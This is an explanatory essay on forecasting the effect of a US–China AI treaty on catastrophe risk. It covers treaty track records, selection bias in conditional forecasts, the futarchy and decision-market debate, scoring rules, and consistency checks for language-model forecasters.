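The closest model for a proper study comes from nuclear policy. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) interviewed and surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants forecast the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, explained their reasoning, and then estimated how specific policies would change that chance.

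Open Nuclear Network's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?* describes a study that tested six policies. Participants thought crisis-communication networks, which would help leaders reach each other in an emergency, and fail-safe reviews had the most potential to reduce nuclear risk. In a fail-safe review, a government checks its own nuclear systems for ways that an accident or an intruder could cause a launch.

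A study of AI risk could copy most of this design. Forecasters would give one baseline and then consider several specific measures, such as a strict treaty, a hotline between American and Chinese AI officials, a requirement to announce large training runs, and audits of each country's leading developers. A ranking of measures would depend less on the baseline, because forecasters who put the risk at 0.5% and at 20% can still agree on which measure would help most.

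The two highest-rated nuclear policies don't require any country to give up weapons, and a government could carry out a fail-safe review without a treaty. If forecasters reached a similar conclusion about AI, officials could take useful steps while a larger agreement remained unlikely. But the comparison may not hold, because a hotline helps when both leaders want to avoid starting a war by mistake, and it would do much less about a company that unknowingly trains a dangerous model.

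Nuclear forecasters also have far more information than AI forecasters. They know roughly how many weapons exist and what those weapons can do, and they can study decades of crises and arms-control treaties. They can still disagree enormously. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their estimates, made in March 2022, ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%.

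The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Samotsvety, which organised the exercise, dropped the highest and lowest estimates and published an aggregate of 24 in a million, with a range of 7 to 61 in a million. Smaller disagreements can compound into a gap like this when an event requires several steps. If two people differ by a factor of ten on each of six steps, always in the same direction, their final answers differ by a factor of a million. A team that splits a treaty forecast into steps should publish the spread of estimates for each one, so that readers can see where forecasters disagree.

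### How often treaties achieve their aims

Forecasts of what a treaty would do can be checked against the record of past treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that only those on trade and finance consistently worked. The review also covered agreements on security, human rights and the environment, among other subjects. It gives reason to doubt that a treaty will work if it neither regulates trade or finance nor includes ways to enforce it.

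A forecaster can apply this by calculating the chance of success implied by their own estimates. In the illustrative example, the risk is 6% without an agreement, 2% if everyone complies and 3.8% if the agreement is merely in force. If a treaty either achieves the full reduction or has no effect, 3.8% implies a 55% chance of success, since 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 6% = 3.8%. That looks optimistic compared with Hoffman and colleagues' results. With a 25% chance of success, the risk under a treaty in force would be 5%.

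There are good reasons to expect a strict AI treaty to do better than the average treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft includes sanctions and, as a last resort, military action, while many treaties have no penalties at all. It would also rely largely on controlling trade in chips, which only a few companies can make, so it has something in common with the treaties that succeeded. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal that goes further, for countries to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't meet the standards.

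The research may also miss some successes. Many of these studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that didn't. If a treaty changes what every government considers acceptable, both groups improve and the comparison shows little effect. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty usually gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea withdrew from it.

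The nuclear example also suggests a reason to expect an AI treaty to do worse. The nuclear treaty could mostly work even though four more states acquired weapons, because each new arsenal added to the danger but was not enough to make the treaty fail. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one developer outside an AI treaty could be enough. A forecaster who shares their view should put less weight on how often treaties improve average behaviour and more on how often they have prevented every violation. Average behaviour is a better guide for a forecaster who expects the main danger to come from many smaller misuses of AI, because each violation prevented would lower the risk a little.

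## Interpreting and testing a forecast made under a treaty

Suppose a panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 16.6% if the US and China sign a strict treaty, and at 8.8% if they don't. Everyone on the panel could give these answers while believing that the treaty would make the world safer in all circumstances, so the forecasts alone don't show that the treaty nearly doubles the danger.

This is possible because the two forecasts differ in more than the treaty. Whatever led governments to sign it, such as a frightening accident, would also affect the risk.

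### What a signature reveals

The 16.6% is a conditional probability, P(C|T), the probability someone would assign to a catastrophe C after learning that governments have signed the treaty T. An official deciding whether to sign needs the *interventional probability*, P(C|do(T)), which is the probability of a catastrophe if an outside intervention brought about the treaty without changing anything that came before it.

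In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

Comparing forecasts of risk with and without a treaty could mislead readers about the treaty's effect, because the reasons governments sign may also affect the risk. If they sign because the danger has become plain, the worlds with a treaty were more dangerous to start with, and the treaty will look worse than it is. It will look better than it is if they sign because they already cooperate well, since those worlds were safer to start with.

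The panel's strange result comes from alarm. Its members expect AI to look either alarming or calm by the time governments decide.

| | Alarming worlds | Calm worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments sign | 50% | 5% |
| Risk without the treaty | 30% | 4% |
| Risk with the treaty | 20% | 2% |

1. Alarming worlds with a treaty have a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%, and calm worlds with one have a probability of 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%. So the chance of a treaty is 18.5%, and 81% of the worlds with a treaty are alarming.
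2. The conditional risk with a treaty is 0.81 × 20% + 0.19 × 2% = 16.6%.
3. Only 18.4% of the worlds without a treaty are alarming, so the conditional risk there is 0.184 × 30% + 0.816 × 4% = 8.8%.
4. The interventional figures keep the original mix of worlds. They are 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4% with the treaty and 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 4% = 11.8% without it.

The treaty lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points, but the conditional forecasts suggest that it raises the risk by 7.8.

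A treaty that has no effect can appear to reduce risk if countries are more likely to sign it when relations are friendly and the risk is already lower. Suppose relations between the US and China have a 20% chance of becoming friendly, and the two countries sign a treaty in 40% of friendly worlds and 5% of tense ones. Suppose also that the risk is 2% in friendly worlds and 8% in tense ones, with or without a treaty. Two-thirds of the worlds with a treaty are then friendly, so the conditional risk is 4.0% with a treaty and 7.2% without one. Someone who took this difference as the treaty's effect would wrongly conclude that it cuts the risk by over 40%.

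Real forecasts probably contain both biases and others. For example, if AI progress stalled, countries would give up less by signing, and the risk would be lower even without a treaty. Setting an early deadline for the treaty and a later one for the catastrophe doesn't remove these biases, because a scare in 2028 could lead to a treaty in 2029 and also be a sign of danger in the 2030s.

### Ways to get closer to the effect

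The simplest remedy is to ask for the interventional probability directly. A form could tell forecasters to imagine that the US and China sign the treaty for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks or how well the two countries get along. However, nobody could ever score the answers, because no such treaty will exist. Forecasters may also imagine different scenarios. Governments that signed without feeling any alarm might have little interest in enforcing the treaty, and only some forecasters would allow for this.

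Some people will also answer the conditional question instead, and forecasting software makes similar mistakes. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tests models that predict trends, using simulated data in which a hidden factor affects both a control and an outcome. When asked what would happen if someone moved the control, the models tend to report the association between the two. Language models can forecast poorly even when they are told explicitly what changed. In a small pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which reruns simulated worlds with one thing changed, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a real change made its forecasts much less accurate, while adding a condition with no content hardly affected them.

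Another remedy is to hold named background facts fixed. Forecasters give the risk with and without a treaty in alarming worlds, then in calm ones, and the organisers combine the answers using the overall chances of alarm and calm, as in step 4. This doubles the number of questions, and it works only if the named facts include everything important that affects both the treaty and the risk. Those facts must also be settled before governments decide on the treaty. For instance, holding the size of training runs in 2035 fixed would hide much of the treaty's intended effect.

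Holding a poorly chosen background fact fixed corrects very little of the bias. Suppose the organisers can't define "alarming", so they use a fatal AI accident instead, which happens in 60% of alarming worlds and 10% of calm ones. With this fact held fixed, the risk is 15.2% with a treaty and 9.5% without one, so the treaty still appears to increase it. Most of the bias remains because many alarming worlds have had no accident, and governments in those worlds are still more likely to sign.

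Organisers can also compare worlds where the treaty passed or failed by so few votes that the outcome was close to random. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, so forecasters could estimate the risk if 67 of 100 senators vote in favour and the risk if 66 do. One senator's vote is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, so the two sets of worlds are otherwise very similar. This assumes that party leaders don't cancel votes they expect to lose. Such close votes are rare, and the result applies only to worlds that have them. In the alarm example, the treaty reduces risk by ten percentage points in alarming worlds and two in calm ones. If 80% of close votes happened in alarming worlds, the comparison would show a reduction of 8.4 points, almost twice the average effect.

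The most reliable remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policy changes that an organisation would otherwise adopt. In the alarm example, 81% of the worlds where governments want to sign are alarming, so the risk after a random rejection would be 25.1%, compared with 16.6% when the treaty goes ahead. The difference is the treaty's effect in the worlds where governments want one.

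A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that the question has to ask forecasters specifically about random rejections. If it covers every world without a treaty, random rejections make up only about 1% of those worlds, and randomising barely changes the forecast. The bigger problem is that a 5% chance of randomly rejecting this treaty would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in the worlds where governments wanted to sign. No government would agree to that for better forecasts. Governments could more easily randomise details, such as which data centres inspectors visit first, but this would show the effect of inspections rather than of the whole treaty.

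### The dispute over decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this problem in *decision markets*, which Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a 20% chance. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson splits each dollar into tickets for every combination of a decision and an outcome. If a ticket that pays when the US moves troops and a war follows costs 3 cents, and a ticket for the troop move alone costs 20 cents, the prices suggest a 15% chance of war if the troops move. Leaders can compare this with the chance that prices suggest if the troops stay.

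In the usual version, the organiser runs one market for each option and refunds all bets on the options not chosen. Hanson calls a government that works this way a *futarchy*. Voters would decide what they want, and the government would use market prices to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. The approach is attractive because anyone who knows something useful about a policy can make money by trading on that knowledge.

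Dynomight objects that the prices in these markets are conditional probabilities, so leaders can't read them as the effects of a policy. Suppose traders bet on nuclear war, depending on whether President Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would price in the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, but also the chance that a president who ordered a no-fly zone would take other risks. The blogger Anders_H made the same general point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

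Dynomight argues that leaders could not solve this by promising to do whatever the market favours, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy tickets that pay out if a coin lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher ticket price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for a ticket on coin B, because other traders may discover which kind of coin it is. If they find that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and everyone who bet on it will get their money back. If they find that it always lands heads, the tickets will pay out.

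Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, turned this into a real market and announced that the truth about coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon raised coin B's price to about 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. The prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed, because everyone knew the truth about coin B by then. Hanson therefore proposes announcing the time of the decision in advance, using only the prices from just before it, and letting people with inside information trade. He says the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the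 prices don't reflect.

Dynomight had also described a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day the organiser has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market and an equal chance of revealing the truth about coin B. A fair price for coin B is about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. Hanson responds by proposing a separate market at each possible moment of decision, with waiting as a third option.

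Dynomight also presents a proof that changing the payouts can't fix the problem. Suppose two traders agree completely about what will happen if a policy goes ahead, but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where a low price stops it. The organiser refunds all bets in those cases, so both traders should pay the same for a ticket under any payout formula, and nobody can tell from the price which trader is right about the policy's overall effect.

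*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders could create the bias themselves, even without inside information. In one example, a market decides whether to approve an economic bailout. If traders believe people approve bailouts only when a crisis is coming, approval will look like bad news, and they may reject a bailout that would have helped. The same could happen to an AI treaty. According to the essay, making 5% of decisions at random would do little good, because traders would still be betting mostly on the other 95%.

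It also finds that manipulation is cheap in another design, where bets count only if the decision was made at random. If officials follow the market's advice 80% of the time and a random choice settles the bets only 1% of the time, a contractor who wants a government contract could profitably risk about 160 times the contract's value on pushing up its own price. A chip company with a stake in an AI treaty would be in the same position.

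The Manifold newsletter is more sympathetic to Hanson. It compares the coin example to gerrymandering, which is a defect of elections but not a reason to abandon them. It also points out that the example depends on someone revealing a decisive secret before the market closes.

Hanson is probably right that careful timing would solve the problem for many business decisions, such as whether to replace a chief executive on a set date. A treaty seems close to the worst case, because negotiations take years, ratification can take several more, and the people who decide have intelligence reports that they can't share with traders. Letting them trade on those reports would leak state secrets through the market.

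### When the condition never happens

A forecast of the risk under a treaty can be scored only if governments sign the treaty. Otherwise the question is *void*, and the forecaster doesn't learn whether the forecast was good. If a strict treaty has a 5% chance of being signed, a question that depends on it has a 95% chance of being void.

This makes a track record very slow to build. Around 100 resolved cases without a catastrophe would cast serious doubt on a 3% forecast (see the section on trust). If each case depends on a policy with a 5% chance of being adopted, the team would need to ask about 2,000 conditional questions for 100 to resolve.

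The incentive to trade also shrinks. Suppose a ticket in the treaty market costs 5 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 10. The trader expects to double their money if governments sign. But there is a 95% chance that governments don't sign and the trader gets a refund without interest, so the expected return is only 5% over the life of the market. A savings account that pays 4% a year would do better after about 15 months.

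Even when a treaty question resolves, forecasters score best on average by reporting the conditional risk. In the alarm example, a panellist who reported the interventional risk of 7.4%, which is the figure the official needs, would on average score worse than one who reported the conditional risk of 16.6%. Organisers who want interventional answers therefore shouldn't pay forecasters according to an ordinary scoring rule.

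Few measurements exist of how accurate conditional forecasts are in practice, and the best-documented case comes from a company rather than a platform such as Metaculus. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes a study by the economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who found that these markets were poorly calibrated. High prices were roughly right, but low and middling prices were much too optimistic. Features whose price fell below its starting level never reached the required level of customer interest.

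The essay suggests that selection may be the cause, since traders may have assumed that Ford would only test a feature if it had some merit. That is plausible, but Ford's handling of the bets is another possible explanation. Ford later said that the markets included features it had never shown to customers, and that it may have cancelled these bets instead of settling them at zero.

Other evidence is even more limited. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that a blogger opened on the results of possible self-experiments. The blogger then ran two of the experiments, on vitamin D₃ and a time-management method. The markets' logarithmic scores were similar, at −0.333 and −0.326, but the blogger admits that drawing a conclusion from two results is "very bad statistical practice". On Manifold, traders used decision markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat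 a single opponent 4–3. The newsletter that reported the result did not consider it a meaningful test.

### When the forecast affects the decision

Governments may well read a forecast before they decide whether to sign a treaty, and this can make it impossible for a single forecast of the overall risk to be right. Suppose the US and China will sign only if a panel puts the overall risk above 10%, and the true risk is 5% with the treaty and 15% without it. If the panel gives a number above 10%, the governments sign and the risk is 5%. If it gives 10% or less, they don't sign and the risk is 15%, so no number the panel gives can be right.

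Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij analyse a similar example, about COVID-19 and social distancing, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). They show that a conditional forecast can avoid the problem. The pair "5% with a treaty, 15% without" is correct whatever the governments decide, as long as the forecast influences the risk only through that decision. If an alarming forecast also frightened AI companies into adding safeguards, the 15% would be wrong again. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules don't generally reward people for giving the correct pair.

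Forecasters can profit from steering a decision that depends on their forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can improve only the forecast for A. But if the expert is honest, the manager hires B, the bets on A are void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert collects the reward.

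In a treaty market, someone who found a flaw in the no-treaty forecast would have a reason to talk governments out of signing, even if they thought the treaty was a good idea.

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the decision maker must choose at random, giving every option some chance, and must divide each forecaster's score by the probability of the option that was chosen. If the manager hires B with 95% probability and A with 5%, scores for A are multiplied by 20 and scores for B by about 1.05. On average, improving the forecast for either candidate then earns the normal reward (0.05 × 20 = 1 for A and 0.95 × 1.05 ≈ 1 for B), so the expert no longer gains by changing who gets the job.

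There is a proof that no scoring rule can reliably reward honesty about every option unless each option has some chance of being chosen. For example, if a manager would never hire candidate A, two experts with completely different opinions of A would expect the same score.

The drawback is that the manager must sometimes hire the worse developer. The less often this happens, the larger the possible payments. If the unlikely option has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, a $100 reward becomes $100,000 when it is. For a treaty, governments would have to let a lottery decide, with at least a small probability, whether to sign. This would also remove the selection bias, because the lottery's result wouldn't depend on how dangerous AI looks. However, such a lottery is even harder to imagine than random inspections.

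There are ways to avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option, so that the decision maker can always choose the best one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a decision maker can instead ask one expert which option is best and set the payment so that an honest recommendation is the most profitable. Their method doesn't guarantee honest probabilities for each option, though, and the payment still depends on an outcome that may be decades away.

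For a treaty, the most practical protection is probably to pay panellists a fixed fee and choose people who don't stand to gain from the decision.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

A team can test whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other without waiting for a treaty. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such checks for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked a model related questions in separate sessions and calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against its answers. The answers failed a check if they were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

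The table shows four of the checks. A, B and C stand for events such as the signing of a treaty, its entry into force and a catastrophe. Each cell gives the result for questions from forecasting platforms, then for questions based on news articles. A high correlation means models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores.

| What must hold | How often OpenAI's o1-mini failed | Correlation with accuracy |
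|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

The multiplication checks are the most promising for testing forecasts about a treaty. Someone who gives a treaty a 5% chance, and a catastrophe a 4% chance if the treaty happens, should give a 0.2% chance that both happen. If they say 1% when asked separately for the chance of both, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

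The correlations come from only a handful of models, and better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that corrected a model's inconsistent answers, and found that this did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. A forecaster who gives every question a 50% probability would pass seven of the ten checks. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence in favour of a forecast, though inconsistency is a good reason to distrust one.

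These models are old, and training seems to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which rewarding models for accurate forecasts also made their answers more consistent. Yet *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says language models usually contradict themselves when asked about each event separately. It also warns that forcing the numbers to agree can make one forecast better and another worse. It suggests using the reasons behind each forecast to decide which one to change, which is good advice for human panels too.

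Consistency checks can't detect the selection problem. In the alarm example, the conditional risks of 16.6% and 8.8% are consistent with the overall risk of 10.2%. The interventional risks of 7.4% and 11.8% fail the same check, because weighting them by the chances of a treaty and no treaty gives 11.0% instead of 10.2%. A team that asked for interventional answers and then applied the law of total probability could wrongly adjust the answers of forecasters who had understood the question.

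### Near-term outcomes and past treaties

A treaty would have effects that people could measure before anyone could check a forecast of the risk up to 2050. Forecasters could predict the size of the largest known training run in the two years after the treaty takes effect, the share of declared data centres that inspectors enter, or whether either country formally accuses the other of a breach. For questions that still make sense without a treaty, they would also forecast what would happen without one. If training runs kept growing as fast as before once the treaty was in force, readers would have little reason to trust a forecast that the treaty would halve the risk.

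These questions also depend on a treaty, so most of them would be void. The team can get results sooner by asking about smaller agreements that are more likely to happen, such as a deal to announce large training runs. Accurate forecasts would show that the forecasters understand how governments behave after signing an agreement, but not that they know how much a limit on computing power reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

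Past treaties offer many more cases. A researcher could write a short description of an agreement as it stood when governments signed it, remove the names and dates, and ask forecasters what happened over the next ten years. The sample should include agreements that never entered into force as well as those that succeeded. Treaties have often failed to achieve their aims, so a panel that expected most of them to work would do badly.

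Keeping the test blind is difficult because most experts would recognise a treaty that limited long-range missiles between two rival powers. The researcher would have to use obscure agreements on subjects such as fisheries or river pollution, which are less like an AI treaty.

Language models have probably been trained on text about any past treaty used to test their forecasts. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because it can't reliably separate later knowledge from earlier knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes subtler ways that later information can leak into a test. In one example, a search limited to older pages returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January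 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer, since someone writing a question forty years after a treaty has probably picked a treaty that turned out to matter.

For past treaties, it isn't possible to observe what would have happened without them, either. If pollution fell after countries signed an agreement, they may have signed it because they were already planning to cut pollution. A blind test can show whether forecasters are good at predicting what follows a treaty, but measuring the treaty's effect requires the same care as it does for AI.

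### Reading a reported gap

In the previous section's illustrative forecast, a panel reports a 3.8% risk with a treaty and a 6% risk without one. An official should first find out which question the panel answered. If the panel was asked for the risk "if the treaty is in force", these are conditional forecasts, and the 2.2-point gap may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction as an estimate of the treaty's effect.

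Selection could explain the whole gap even if the treaty does nothing. Suppose the risk is 2% when the US and China are on friendly terms and 8% when they aren't, with or without a treaty. The panel would still report 3.8% with a treaty and 6% without one if it thought relations were friendly in 70% of the worlds with a treaty and a third of the worlds without one. That difference seems believable, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the treaty works. The organisers can quickly ask panellists how likely friendly relations are in each case. If they say about equally likely, friendly relations can't explain the gap.

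The official should then look for forecasts that hold the main background facts fixed. A treaty that lowers the risk in both friendly and tense worlds, and in alarming and calm ones, has much stronger support than one that lowers it only in the overall comparison. If the panel collected only the two overall forecasts, the official can still ask its members directly whether they think signing would reduce the risk, and why.

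By the time governments have a text to sign, officials will also know things that the panel had to guess. In the alarm example, they would know whether AI had become alarming. The relevant forecasts would be 30% without the treaty and 20% with it if AI had become alarming, and 4% and 2% if it hadn't. Officials would use one of these pairs instead of the 16.6% and 8.8% that the panel reported.
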